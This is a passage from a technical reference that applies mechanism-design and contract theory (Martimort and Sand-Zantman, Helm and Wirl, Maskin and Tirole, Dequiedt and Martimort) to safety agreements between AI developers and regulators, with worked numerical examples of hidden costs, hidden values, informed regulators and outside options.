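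The model also treats a unit of effort as equally valuable whoever makes it. This is accurate for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Martimort and Sand-Zantman suggest that rich countries such as the United States may be among the least efficient at cutting emissions, once political and opportunity costs are counted. Those countries would then pay into the fund and keep emitting, while poorer countries cut emissions at a profit. The AI counterpart is a leading developer with a lot of revenue at stake. It would pay the flat fee and do nothing extra, and the fund would buy additional safety from companies whose models are less capable and probably less dangerous. If the leader's safety effort matters most, the agreement would fund extra effort where it matters less.

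## Why it matters whether costs or benefits are hidden

Martimort and Sand-Zantman assume that a developer hides its costs, but it could instead hide how much it values safety. Helm and Wirl (2016), in *Multilateral externalities*, use the same framework but make benefits private instead of costs. They report that this changes both the contract and the outcome of a permit market, but has no effect when there is no contract and no intervention in the market. The derivations and figures below are this reference's own calculations, which apply Martimort and Sand-Zantman's method to hidden values.

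### Same behaviour, different contracts

Without payments, a developer with hidden costs has the payoff αe + (1 − α)E − e²/(2θ). Multiplying this by θ gives

θ(αe + (1 − α)E) − e²/2

This is the payoff of a developer whose costs are known to everybody and whose hidden type θ measures how much it values its own and others' safety. Multiplying a payoff by a positive number never changes which of two outcomes a developer prefers. This developer and the one with hidden costs therefore both choose e = αθ when left alone, and an observer could not tell them apart even after watching them for years.

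Payments break the equivalence. The two payoffs are then

- Costs hidden: U = t + αe + (1 − α)E − e²/(2θ)
- Values hidden: V = t + θ(αe + (1 − α)E) − e²/2

Neither payoff multiplies the payment t by θ. Multiplying the first payoff by θ would now turn t into θt, so a developer with hidden costs and θ = 2 is like a developer with hidden values that also finds money twice as useful. All developers would pay the same amount for an extra unit of safety from their rivals when costs are hidden, but some would pay much more than others when values are hidden, even though they would all need the same compensation for a given amount of work.

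The first best changes too. With hidden costs it was e = θ. With hidden values, safety costs every developer the same. A unit of effort is worth αθ to the developer that makes it and (1 − α)m to everyone together, where m is the mean of θ. The first best is therefore

e = αθ + (1 − α)m

Average effort is m in both cases, but with hidden values the work is spread more evenly.

Whether an agreement can reach the first best depends on the rents it must leave developers. A developer that picks the option meant for a slightly less concerned developer values the same safety slightly more than that developer would, so the payoff from signing must rise with θ at the rate αe + (1 − α)E. The payoff from refusing is θ times its hidden-cost counterpart, or α²θ²/2 + α(1 − α)mθ, which rises more slowly with θ. At the first best, the two rates differ by (1 − α)m. The average developer must therefore gain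 (1 − α)m(m − θmin) more from signing than the least concerned developer does.

Under the first-best agreement, each developer raises its effort by (1 − α)m. The first unit of that increase has a net value of (1 − α)m and the last a net value of zero, so the average gain is (1 − α)²m²/2. The least concerned developer signs if this covers the rents:

(1 − α)²m²/2 ≥ (1 − α)m(m − θmin), or α ≤ 2θmin/m − 1

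For θ uniform between 1 and 2, the limit on α with hidden values is 1/0.75 − 1 = 1/3, compared with 1/2 with hidden costs. If α is between 1/3 and 1/2, an agreement can reach the first best when developers hide their costs but not when they hide their values.

| θ uniform on [1, 2], α = 0.4 | Costs hidden | Values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without an agreement | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| First-best effort | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
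| Price at which a duty of 1.5 trades | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average gain that the first best creates | 0.270 | 0.405 |
| Average gain needed to get all to sign and choose honestly | 0.210 | 0.450 |

(The gains are comparable within a column but not between columns, because the two models put different values on the same safety.)

In both groups, a tradable duty of 1.5 units per developer produces first-best effort if everyone accepts it. With hidden costs, everyone does. With hidden values, the least concerned developer would make 1.3 units, buy the other 0.2 at a price of 0.90, and end up with a payoff of 0.395. It gets 0.44 by refusing, so it refuses and the agreement dissolves.

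The gap between the two cases widens quickly as developers become more different. If the highest θ is r times the lowest, the limit for α is 1/r with hidden costs and (3 − r)/(1 + r) with hidden values. The second limit falls to zero at r = 3, which the case of α = 0 explains. Developers then do nothing on their own, and the first best requires the same effort m from each, at a cost of m²/2. The least concerned developer values the result at θmin × m, which covers the cost only if θmin is at least half the mean. Companies' estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is probably differ by much more than a factor of three. If those estimates are the hidden information, the first best is out of reach however large the spillovers are.

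How much is lost by missing the first best depends on α. At α = 0.4, the regulator can lower the duty from 1.5 to 1.4, which trades at a price of 0.80. Everyone then signs, and the agreement keeps 99% of the possible gain. At α = 0.65, the loss is large.

| Share of the possible gain achieved at α = 0.65 | Costs hidden | Values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best tradable duty that everyone accepts | 82% | 18% |
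| Best full schedule of payments | 91% | 57% |

When values are hidden, the largest duty that everyone accepts at α = 0.65 is 1.025, barely above the average of 0.975 that developers do without any agreement. A market in duties then achieves less than a third of what the full schedule achieves.

Under the full schedule with hidden values, even the developer at the top of the range makes less than its first-best effort, 1.71 instead of 1.825 at α = 0.65. Every developer's effort adds to the safety that all developers enjoy, and so raises the rents of those who value safety more. The regulator therefore has a reason to cut everyone's effort a little. It asks the least concerned developer for 0.642, slightly below the 0.65 that this developer would choose alone, which could not happen with hidden costs.

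### The value of other developers' safety

So far θ has multiplied the whole benefit. Suppose it multiplies only what a developer gains from its own effort, while every developer puts the same known weight w on the safety that spills over from everyone:

V = t + αθe + w(1 − α)E − e²/2

Left alone, the developer still chooses αθ. The same steps as before now give the limit

α ≤ w / (w + 2(m − θmin))

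In the uniform example, this limit is 1/2 if w is 1, the same as with hidden costs. Setting w at 1.5, the average weight in the earlier calculation, gives a fairer comparison because it leaves first-best effort and the possible gain unchanged. The limit is then 0.6. So hiding the value of a developer's own safety work does no more damage than hiding its cost, and the fall to 1/3 comes entirely from the hidden value of other developers' work.

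A developer benefits from the others' extra effort whatever weight it claims to put on the shared benefit. At α = 0.4, the first-best agreement raises average effort from 0.6 to 1.5, and 0.6 of each extra unit goes to everyone. This shared benefit is worth 0.54 to a developer that gives it a weight of θ = 1 and 1.08 to one with θ = 2. If all developers had a known weight of 1.5, it would be worth 0.81 to each, and the regulator could recover all of it through a flat fee. When the weight is hidden, a developer with θ = 2 can claim to have θ = 1 and still get the full 1.08. The regulator cannot charge it more for this benefit without giving it a reason to lie, so the developer that cares least limits what everyone pays.

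The value an AI developer gets from its own safety work depends on its customers, legal exposure and reputation, and an outsider can estimate some of this. The value it gets from a rival's safety work depends on how likely it thinks a serious accident is, how much an accident elsewhere would hurt it, and how much it cares about people outside the company. These factors are harder to observe, and the second calculation suggests that it is more damaging for a regulator not to know them.

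The reluctant party also changes, from the developer with the highest costs to the one that worries least about accidents. An agreement has to leave that developer no worse off by its own estimate of the danger, even if everyone else thinks the estimate is far too low.

### When the party offering the contract can also hold back

A regulator that builds no AI can offer only money or favours. A developer proposing terms to a rival, or a government with its own AI programme, can also offer to restrain its own AI development. Helm and Wirl (2014), in *The principal–agent model with multilateral externalities*, study this case for two countries. One country offers the other a contract without knowing how much the other would pay for lower emissions. Since total emissions harm both countries, the proposer can offer cuts in its own emissions as part of the compensation.

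They find that the best contracts equalise the marginal cost of cutting emissions in the two countries, so a competitive permit market can implement them. The second-best schedule for hidden costs did not have this property. The payments can be constant, fall as the other country cuts more, or even become negative, in which case the other country both cuts its emissions and pays the proposer.

A small example, also constructed for this report, reproduces most of these results. A proposer values each unit of total safety at 0.5. Its partner values each unit at θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and known only to the partner. Effort e costs either party e²/2. Without a contract, the proposer produces 0.5 units of safety and the partner produces θ. With one, the partner chooses from a menu of options, each specifying both parties' efforts and a payment.

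| Partner's θ | Effort alone (partner, proposer) | Effort under the contract (each) | Payment to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.50 |

The efforts are equal because the partner hides how much it values safety. Its rent comes from being able to understate that value, which depends only on the total effort. Moving a unit of work from one party to the other leaves the rent unchanged, so the proposer chooses the split with the lowest total cost. If the partner hid its costs instead, its rent would depend on its own effort, and the proposer would want to shift work away from it.

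A partner with θ below 0.5 is just willing to sign. The contract leaves the total supplied unchanged but splits it differently, whereas developers on the flat option in the hidden-cost model carry on as before. At θ = 0.1, the parties would supply 0.6 units with or without the contract, but supplying 0.3 each costs less than supplying 0.1 and 0.5. The partner gets 0.055 whether or not it signs, and the proposer keeps the saving of 0.04. As Helm and Wirl put it, the outside option can bind without the contract being a copy of it.

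It also means the proposer makes less effort than it would alone, 0.3 instead of 0.5. Helm and Wirl likewise find that a contract can increase the proposer's emissions when the other country has a low willingness to pay. A safety agreement between two AI developers could lead the more careful one to make less effort. In the example, total safety does not fall, but if the more careful developer also has the more dangerous systems, an even split makes everyone less safe.

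At the other end, when a partner with θ = 1 signs, the proposer's effort triples, rising by one unit. That unit is worth 1 to the partner, so it is willing to raise its own effort from 1 to 1.5 and also pay 0.50. The developer that cares most about safety may thus be willing to pay for its rivals' restraint, a deal that a regulator would miss if it thought of incentive contracts as subsidies for safety.

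Helm and Wirl also find that a contract can leave the proposer worse off than no contract if the other country turns out to have a high willingness to pay. The proposer commits to the whole menu before it knows the other country's willingness to pay, so it can lose in some cases and still gain on average. A developer that found itself in a losing case would want to withdraw its offer. This is the commitment problem of the one-developer menu with the roles reversed.

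### When one side cannot pay

Negative payments may be impossible. A small company may have no cash, and it may be politically unacceptable for those at risk from a product to pay its maker. *Pollution Claim Settlements Reconsidered* (Goldlücke and Schmitz, 2018) examines the effect of a cap on such payments when one party's harm is hidden and that party learns its size only after signing.

In their model, a firm wants to pollute near a town that has the right to refuse any pollution. The firm offers the town a contract with a menu of options. The town accepts or rejects the contract before privately learning how much each unit of pollution hurts. If it accepted, it then picks an option from the menu. Their examples include a town considering a fracking permit before anyone fully knows the effects. An AI counterpart would be a government that licenses a new kind of system and discovers the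 harm once people are using it.

If the town learns the harm only after signing the contract, this causes no loss as long as the town can pay what it owes. The firm lets the town choose the production level and pays it the whole profit, minus a fixed sum. The town then weighs the full profit against the full harm and chooses the first-best level, and the firm sets the fixed sum to collect the expected gain. But if the harm turns out to be large, the town chooses little or no production and still owes the fixed sum.

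Goldlücke and Schmitz illustrate the effect of a cap with an example in which the harm per unit is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. The firm earns 3 per unit and can produce at most one unit. The first best is to produce one unit when the harm is 1 or 2 and nothing when it is 4. To collect the full expected gain of 1 under that plan, the firm would need the town to pay it 1/3 whenever the harm is 4. If the town cannot pay anything, the firm's best contract lets the town choose between one unit of production with compensation of 1.75 and one eighth of a unit with no compensation. A town with the highest harm chooses the second option and loses 0.5. The town still signs because it breaks even on average across the three cases.

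When the firm cannot collect more money, it in effect takes the rest by polluting more. Goldlücke and Schmitz prove that, with a continuous range of harms and a cap that has an effect, the firm produces too little when harm is low and too much when harm is high, except in limiting cases where production is already at zero or its maximum. They interpret the contract as a guaranteed minimum of production plus a scale of compensation for anything above it, with the town free to set a limit above the minimum. The cap has no effect when there are only two possible levels of harm, so a regulator who reasoned from such an example would miss the problem.

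The contracts in the earlier models all required too little effort from those with high costs or low concern. The contract here is worse for safety because it allows excessive production when the town discovers that the product is very harmful. An AI licence might include a similar guaranteed minimum, in the form of a promise that the government will not withdraw a system completely, whatever it learns.

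The result depends on several assumptions that a safety regulator could change. One is that the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the town has enough bargaining power, or a good enough alternative use for its land, the distortion disappears because the firm no longer needs to extract anything from an unlucky town. The excess also disappears if the town learns its harm before signing, since it will then not accept a loss and the cap on payments stops mattering. The firm must instead leave a rent to towns with low harm, and it produces too little. Goldlücke and Schmitz show that total welfare can be higher in this case than when the town learns later, but only if payments are capped in the later case. For AI, this is an argument for testing before a licence is agreed, since the government may already be bound by the time later evidence arrives.

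The number of affected parties also matters. In an earlier model, Rob shows that if each party knows its harm before signing, bargaining can lose nearly all of the possible gain as the number of parties grows. Goldlücke and Schmitz show that if the parties learn their harm only after signing, the proportional loss becomes negligible, provided that production is worthwhile on average. The firm can pay everybody the expected harm and produce, because individual harms average out. This requires the harms to be independent, so it would not work for an AI accident that hurts many people at once.

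### Telling the cases apart

Both kinds of developer choose αθ without a reward, so a regulator can tell them apart only by how they respond to one. At a payment of p per unit, a developer with hidden costs chooses (α + p)θ, while one with hidden values chooses αθ + p. The developers that already do the most therefore respond the most when costs are hidden, whereas all developers respond by the same amount when values are hidden.

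Suppose α is 0.4 and a reward of 0.2 per unit becomes available, perhaps because an insurer lowers its premiums for tested models. The least active developer goes from 0.4 to 0.6 whether it hides its costs or its values. The most active one goes from 0.8 to 1.2 if it hides its costs and to 1.0 if it hides its values. The regulator can therefore learn which is hidden from how the most active developers respond, but not from a trial limited to the least active.

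Developers may well differ in both their costs and how much they value safety. Helm and Wirl's *Climate policies with private information* starts from the observation that countries often have private information about their costs and their willingness to pay. Suppose a developer's effort at a reward p is c(αv + p), where c measures how cheaply it provides safety and v measures how much it values safety. The regulator can infer only the product of c and v from the developer's effort without a reward, but it can infer c from the developer's response to the reward, and then work out v if it knows α. This is harder in practice because there are only a few developers, their circumstances change from month to month, and a developer that knew the results would determine its contract would have a reason to disguise its response.

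Even a perfect trial would not reveal how much a developer values other developers' safety. No developer can change the average E by itself, so how much it values the others' safety affects neither what it does alone nor how it responds to a reward. A developer reveals this value only when it can give something up in exchange for restraint by its rivals. A regulator could ask each developer how much it would pay, or how much extra safety work it would accept, if the others did more. Binding answers are more informative than public statements. A company gains from telling customers that it cares a great deal about safety, but once its fee depends on its answer, it gains from appearing indifferent.

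If the regulator cannot find out whether developers are hiding their costs or their values, the smaller duty is the better choice because less is lost if the regulator guesses wrong. At α = 0.4, it would set a tradable duty of 1.5 if it assumed hidden costs and a duty of 1.4 if it assumed hidden values. If it sets 1.5 and developers are in fact hiding their values, the least concerned one refuses to sign and the whole gain is lost. If it sets 1.4 and developers are in fact hiding their costs, everyone still signs and the agreement loses only about 1% of the possible gain.

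At α = 0.65, a cautious duty of 1.025 is acceptable whether costs or values are hidden, but it achieves only 18% of the possible gain in either case. A duty of 1.275 achieves 82% if costs are hidden and nothing if values are hidden. A regulator that wanted only to maximise the expected share of the gain would choose the larger duty if it thought the chance of hidden costs was above about 22%, even though that would carry a substantial risk that the agreement dissolves.

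## When the regulator holds the private information

A regulator may also know things that developers do not. A government institute may have run confidential tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, or an intelligence agency may have learned that somebody is trying to steal the model. A regulator that negotiates with several developers knows what each has said about its costs. In contract theory, the principal proposes a contract and the agent accepts or refuses it. A principal with private information is called an informed principal.

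A regulator can reveal its private information through the contract it offers. If it asks for strict measures only when its tests have gone badly, a developer can infer the test results from the offer. To conceal its information, the regulator must make the same offer whatever it knows, but the offer it prefers depends on what it knows. Myerson (1983) described this dilemma in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*.

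The regulator can keep its offer from revealing what it knows by postponing its choice until after the developer has signed. Suppose it would offer contract A if it knew that harm was high and contract B if it knew that harm was low. It can instead always offer a combined contract, under which it later announces the level of harm and A or B applies accordingly. A developer that would have accepted A and B separately also accepts the combination, and the outcome is the same.

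A combined contract must also satisfy incentive compatibility for the regulator, meaning that the regulator has no reason to announce the wrong level of harm. The developer's participation constraint becomes easier to meet, because a developer that cannot tell which case it is in only needs the contract to be acceptable on average.

### When the developer has no stake in the information

Suppose first that the regulator's information does not affect the developer's payoff, which economists call the case of private values. For example, the regulator might know how much voters care about safety, or how badly an accident would hurt people who have no dealings with the developer.

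Suppose a developer's known cost of providing safety level s is s²/2. Each unit of safety prevents harm worth 4 if harm is high and 3 if it is low. All of the harm falls on others, so the developer requires a payment of s²/2 in either case. A regulator that knows harm is high pays 8 for a safety level of 4, and one that knows harm is low pays 4.5 for a level of 3. Neither would gain from making the other's offer, so it does not matter that the offer reveals the regulator's information.

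In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, Maskin and Tirole (1990) proved a stronger result for private values, that the principal generally does strictly better than it would if the agent knew the principal's information. The agent's constraints need to hold only on average across the principal's possible types, so the principal can violate a constraint for one type and make up for it with another. Maskin and Tirole compare this to a market in which the types trade slack in the agent's constraints.

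The gain disappears when payoffs are linear in money, as they are in all the contracts so far. *Informed Principal and Countervailing Incentives* credits Maskin and Tirole with showing that, in this case, a principal with private information neither gains nor loses if that information is revealed before contracting. The two-type menu suggests why. Paying every developer one unit less is worth 1 to the regulator, and paying only the low-cost developer one unit less is worth 1/2, whether the regulator values safety at 3 or at 4. Since all the regulator's types value slack equally, they can't gain by trading it. The note adds that the result can fail under countervailing incentives, where an agent has reasons both to overstate and to understate its type.

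Myerson proposed a solution called the neutral optimum, which balances the conflicting interests of the principal's possible types but is hard to compute. In *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) prove that with private values every neutral optimum is also a solution in Maskin and Tirole's sense. If payoffs are also linear in money, it is the contract the principal would have chosen before learning anything. Their proof assumes that the parties' private information is statistically independent. Under these assumptions, a safety regulator neither gains nor loses by keeping its information private.

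### Claiming that harm is high

The result changes if the developer bears part of the harm. Economists call this case common values. The following example fits the framework of the works cited here, though none of them contains it.

A government wants a developer to protect a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service. The developer cannot do this without the government's help, so if it refuses to sign, nothing happens and it gets zero. Costs and harms are as before, except that a quarter of the harm now falls on the developer. With h standing for the harm prevented per unit of safety, either 3 or 4, the payoffs are

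- Developer: t + hs/4 − s²/2
- Regulator: 3hs/4 − t

The regulator knows h and the developer does not. (The developer would agree with the regulator if it saw the same evidence. Lasting disagreement about risk is a different problem.)

If the developer could see h, it would accept any payment of at least s²/2 − hs/4. The regulator would then ask for a level of 4, pay 4, and net 8 when harm is high, or ask for a level of 3, pay 2.25, and net 4.5 when harm is low.

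When the developer cannot see h, a regulator that knows harm is low can claim that it is high and offer 4 for a level of 4. A developer that believed the claim would accept, although it would require 5 if it knew the truth. The regulator would net 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 4.5, and the developer would lose 1. A developer that anticipates this will not rely on the claim, even when it is true.

To be believed, a regulator that knows harm is high has to offer something that it would not offer if harm were low. Such an offer must satisfy

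2.25s − t ≤ 4.5

The left side is what a regulator that knew harm was low would net from the offer, and the right side is what it would get by being honest. One way to meet the condition is to pay 4.5 instead of 4 for the same level. A cheaper way is to ask for more safety and pay the developer's full cost of providing it, which means raising the level to 4.5 and the payment to 5.625.

| Offer when harm is high | Regulator's net | Net from the same offer if harm were low | Developer's gain |
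|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for 4 (developer can see h) | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 for 4.5 (higher payment) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 for 5.625 (higher level) | 7.875 | 4.5 | 0 |

The higher safety level works as a signal because an extra unit of safety is worth 3 to the regulator when harm is high but only 2.25 when it is low, while a unit of money is worth the same in both cases. The regulator can therefore credibly show that harm is high by offering a stricter standard than the evidence justifies and the money to pay for it.

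The regulator bears the whole cost of 0.125, and only when harm is high. The developer breaks even, and a regulator that knows harm is low still gets 4.5. The 0.125 is a loss to society because the last half unit of safety costs more than the harm it prevents. The extra payment is not a loss to society, since the developer receives it. A regulator that values each unit of the developer's profit at more than three quarters of a unit of its own money should therefore prefer to overpay.

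Maskin and Tirole analysed common values in a second paper in 1992, and Balkenborg and Makris (2015) summarise and extend the result in *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems*. The offers of 3 for 2.25 and 4.5 for 5.625 form the Rothschild-Stiglitz-Wilson allocation, the best pair for the regulator among those that the developer would accept whatever it believed about harm, so it is a safe choice for a regulator that does not know how worried the developer already is. It remains an equilibrium even when the regulator could do better in both cases, but then every feasible contract that improves on it for the regulator is an equilibrium too.

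In the example, this happens if the developer initially puts the probability of high harm above 0.6. At a probability of 0.9, the regulator can offer a combined contract with two options and choose between them after the developer has signed. It picks a level of 4.08 for a payment of 4.30 if harm is high, and a level of 3 for a payment of 1.86 if harm is low. The developer gains about 0.04 if harm is high, loses 0.39 if it is low, and breaks even on average. The regulator nets 7.95 if harm is high and 4.89 if it is low, more than the 7.875 and 4.5 it gets from the safe pair.

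These figures follow a rule that Balkenborg and Makris propose for choosing among the equilibria. The rule guarantees a regulator that knows harm is low the payoff it could get if everyone knew this. Subject to that guarantee, it maximizes the payoff of a regulator that knows harm is high. They show that with two levels of harm, the result is also the only neutral optimum. A regulator therefore needs little excess strictness to be believed when developers already think high harm is likely, and needs the most when they doubt that the danger is serious.

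### Comparing developers' reports

A regulator also gains private knowledge from what developers report to it. If developers' costs are related, as they probably are in AI, the regulator can check one report against another. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that such comparisons can eliminate information rents.

Suppose the two-type menu now applies to two developers. Safety is still worth 4 per unit to the regulator, and a level s still costs a cheap developer s²/2 and a costly one s². Each developer is equally likely to be cheap or costly, and the probability that both are the same type is 0.6. The regulator asks each for the first-best level for its reported type, which is 4 for cheap and 2 for costly. A developer that reports cheap receives its cost of 8. A developer that reports costly receives 8 if the other also reports costly, but pays 2 if the other reports cheap.

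A high-cost developer that reports its type truthfully expects a payment of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4, which equals its cost. A low-cost developer posing as high-cost expects only 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2, because the other developer is more likely to be low-cost too. A level of 2 costs it the same amount, so it gains nothing by lying. Both developers make first-best effort without earning any rent, and the regulator nets 6 from each on average, as if it could see their types. The best menu that doesn't compare the developers nets 5.33.

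In theory, any correlation between the developers' types is enough, but a weaker correlation requires larger payments. If the two developers are the same type with probability 0.51, a developer that reports being costly must receive 53 in one case and pay 47 in the other. At 0.5, the comparison is useless, and the cheap developer's rent jumps back to 0.89.

Dequiedt and Martimort (2007), in *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, treat this jump as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. They also note that earlier critics had found such schemes to be limited when agents cannot pay large penalties, dislike risk, can leave once they see the outcome, or collude. All four conditions seem plausible for AI developers. A small company could not pay 47, and two companies that both report "costly" each receive 8, so they have a reason to coordinate.

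### Confidential talks

The comparison also requires developers to trust the regulator. If the regulator talks to each developer separately and in confidence, it can lie to each about what the other reported. When both report that they are costly, it owes each of them 8, but if it tells each one that the other reported cheap, it collects 2 from each instead. A developer that expects this will not sign.

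In *Mechanism Design with Bilateral Contracting*, Dequiedt and Martimort (2008) prove a version of the revelation principle for a setting where everyone can see the contracts, but only the principal sees all the reports and agents cannot observe what the others do or receive. The principal loses nothing by considering only contracts under which agents report truthfully and the principal has no reason to misstate what one agent said when dealing with another. Secret offers create a further problem, which Segal analysed.

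If each developer's safety is valuable independently of the other's, the second condition has a simple form. For a given report by developer A, the regulator must net the same amount from A whatever it says B reported. In the example this means that

4s − t = a constant that depends only on A's own report

If the safety level is fixed, the payment must be fixed too, and the comparison has no effect. But the regulator can still let the level and the payment vary together. Dequiedt and Martimort call the result a sell-out contract, in which the developer in effect pays a fee that depends on its own report and receives the full value of the safety it provides. The regulator therefore has no stake in the safety level.

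| Contract for each developer | Reports costly, other reports costly | Reports costly, other reports cheap | Cheap developer's rent | Regulator's average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 1.33 for 1.78 | 1.33 for 1.78 | 0.89 | 5.33 |
| Comparison, reports visible | 2 for 8 | 2 for −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Comparison, confidential talks | 1.6 for 3.07 | 0.8 for −0.13 | 0.45 | 5.44 |

The last row applies their method to the two developers. If the other developer also reports high costs, A's claim is more credible, so the regulator has less reason to cut A's level. If the other reports low costs, the regulator cuts A's level further. The regulator nets 3.33 from A either way and gains nothing by lying. Comparing the reports still helps, but confidentiality removes 84% of the benefit. The jump also disappears, because the contract gradually approaches the ordinary menu as the correlation weakens.

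Even the remaining benefit of comparing reports can disappear. Dequiedt and Martimort show that separate contracts become optimal if, whatever the other agent reports, each agent must do best by telling the truth and must not lose by taking part. In the example, a high-cost developer loses 0.77 when the other reports low costs. Separate contracts are also the best in a broad class if agents know each other's types and collude. There are only a few AI developers and staff move between them, so a regulator that negotiates in confidence should probably not expect to gain much from comparing reports.

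The condition becomes harder to meet if one developer's safety work can replace another's, as it might when either could build a shared testing tool. What the regulator tells one developer then also affects the value of the other's work. Dequiedt and Martimort find that the regulator should make each developer's level of work less sensitive to the other's report. Their result for auctions applies when a regulator invites confidential bids for a single piece of safety work. The regulator can understate the second-lowest bid if the winner is paid that amount, whereas a winner paid its own bid can check the payment itself.

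The published version of this work, *Vertical Contracting with Informational Opportunism* (2015), applies the analysis to a manufacturer and its retailers and finds sell-out contracts optimal in a wide range of circumstances. Unlike a manufacturer, a safety regulator might not profit personally from the money it withholds, which could weaken the temptation. But it may be just as tempted to tell each developer that its rivals have offered to do more.

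### Acting before the talks

An informed party can also reveal what it knows before it offers any contract. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, model countries that choose their emissions once before a climate agreement and once under it. Each country privately knows whether pollution harms it a lot or a little. The others observe its early emissions, revise their beliefs about the damage and then agree on emissions targets for everyone, which are lower when the evidence of damage is stronger.

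A country that convinces others that it suffers high damage from emissions gains from their larger cuts but has to accept a stricter target itself. If the gain outweighs the burden of the stricter target, a low-damage country wants to pass for a high-damage one. A high-damage country can then distinguish itself by cutting its early emissions so far below the level it would otherwise choose that a low-damage country would not imitate it, even if doing so convinced everyone. This works only if the cut costs the high-damage country less, relative to what it gains, than it would cost a low-damage country. Brandt and Nannerup argue that a rational country would cut just enough to be believed.

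Brandt and Nannerup contrast their model with an earlier one by Hoel, in which a country that cuts emissions unilaterally causes the others to do less. In their model, the others do more because they learn something from the cut. But if the burden of a stricter target outweighs the gain, countries delay action to look unconcerned. Brandt and Nannerup suggest that the European Union's proposal to cut emissions by 30% could have been a signal of concern. They do not test this, and they acknowledge doubts about whether governments behave as game theory assumes.

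The same reasoning could apply to a government with its own AI programme, or to a developer whose internal tests have alarmed it. Either could delay one of its own systems before asking others for restraint. The delay would be informative only if a party that had found nothing alarming would not accept the same delay. A short delay to a product that was already late would therefore be weak evidence of real concern.

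Early action can cost the regulator more than a strict contract. In the theft example, a regulator that wasted money before the talks would have to spend 0.5 to be believed, because a regulator gains 0.5 by falsely claiming that harm is high. The stricter standard costs it only 0.125. An early measure that is useful in itself, and more useful when harm is high, would cost less than wasting money.

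### Publishing the results

Publication makes signalling unnecessary if developers can verify what the regulator publishes. In the theft example, a regulator with proof of high harm could return to a level of 4 for a payment of 4. It would publish that proof even without a duty to do so, because a developer that knew the tests had taken place would take silence to mean that harm was low. Economists call this unraveling. Skreta and Koessler show that in disclosure games the outcome is interim optimal, which means roughly that no set of the informed party's types has a better alternative that the other side would accept if it knew the proposal came from those types.

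In this example, publication raises the regulator's net, averaged over high and low harm, by at most 0.075, or about 1%, and by less if developers already think that high harm is very likely. Even a modest drawback could outweigh this gain. A detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks may help attackers, and a report based on intelligence may expose its source. Publication also doesn't always help the party that holds the information. Skreta finds settings in which a seller does best by disclosing nothing.

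A regulator that wants a developer to believe its claims about harm could show the test results to that developer alone, under a duty of confidentiality. This would avoid most of the security risk of making the results public.

Disclosure is a worse remedy when the private information consists of other developers' reports. Publishing the reports would stop the regulator from misstating them, but each developer would also learn what safety costs its rivals. Dequiedt and Martimort note that public communication makes it easier for agents to coordinate against the principal. An independent auditor who saw all the reports could check that each payment followed the agreed rule without disclosing anyone's costs. Dequiedt and Martimort's model rules out such an intermediary by assumption, because an honest one would make the full comparison possible again. The developers would then have to trust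 the auditor not to share the reports or side with the regulator.

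## What happens when developers can act outside the agreement

The agreement for many developers rests on a strong assumption about refusal: if one developer stays out, the agreement dissolves and everybody returns to the no-agreement effort, αθ. Martimort and Sand-Zantman also examine two other fallbacks. Under one of them no agreement can improve on the no-agreement outcome, and under the other the first best is always attainable. (The worked examples below are this reference's own calculations, mostly with the earlier values α = 0.65 and θ uniform between 1 and 2.)

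### If the others carry on

If the remaining developers carry on exactly as before when one refuses, no agreement can raise anyone's effort. The proof works for any number of developers.

A unit of effort is worth a = α + (1 − α)/n to the developer that makes it, because the developer keeps α and gets back its own share of the spillover. Without an agreement, it chooses effort aθ, which gives it the highest net benefit. A developer that refuses to sign can still choose aθ and gets the same safety from the others, so it signs only if the agreement leaves it at least as well off. The agreement must therefore pay a developer if it requires any other effort, and a developer required to make effort aθ will not pay to join. Since no developer pays in, the agreement cannot pay anyone unless it has outside money. Without that money, every developer makes effort aθ.

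The two-option menu would run a deficit if refusing it changed nothing. It charged 0.141 for the flat option and 0.517 for the incentive option, which came with a subsidy of 0.35 per unit. No developer would pay 0.141 to keep doing what it was already doing. Only developers with θ above about 1.79 would choose the incentive option. Each of them would pay 0.517 and collect at least 0.63 in subsidies, with no fees from other developers to cover the difference.

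Martimort and Sand-Zantman conclude that a treaty must make its members' obligations depend on who else joins. They point out that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, did this to some extent, since it came into force only after countries responsible for 55% of emissions had ratified it. Such a clause deters a country from refusing only if its refusal would leave the total below the threshold.

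### Threats that hurt the party making them

At the other extreme, the remaining developers respond to a refusal by cutting their effort to zero. A developer that refuses then gets only α²θ/2. The first-best agreement can give the least efficient developer θmin/2, which is more for any α, so everyone signs.

For the least efficient developer in the example (θ = 1), signing the first-best agreement is worth 0.5. The value of refusing depends on the response:

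| What the others do after a refusal | Their average effort | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at first-best effort | 1.5 | 0.736 |
| Return to the no-agreement outcome | 0.975 | 0.553 |
| Cut a little further | 0.825 | 0.5 |
| Stop all safety effort | 0 | 0.211 |

A partial threat is enough to make the least efficient developer sign. It signs if the others would otherwise cut their average effort to (1 + α)θmin/2 or less, which is 0.825 here, about 15% below their effort without any agreement. But carrying out even this smaller threat would lower their own payoffs by 0.06 on average, about two thirds of what they would have gained from the first best.

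Martimort and Sand-Zantman call the zero-effort threat unrealistic for this reason. The threat is even less realistic for AI, because much of the harm would fall on people who have no part in the negotiation. A company could hardly announce that it will stop testing its models for dangerous capabilities until a rival signs the agreement, and a regulator could not endorse such a plan.

Returning to αθ is easier to believe, because it is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. But the developers that signed might prefer to keep a smaller agreement among themselves. Suppose there are five identical developers with θ = 1 and no private information, and those that sign always choose the effort best for them as a group.

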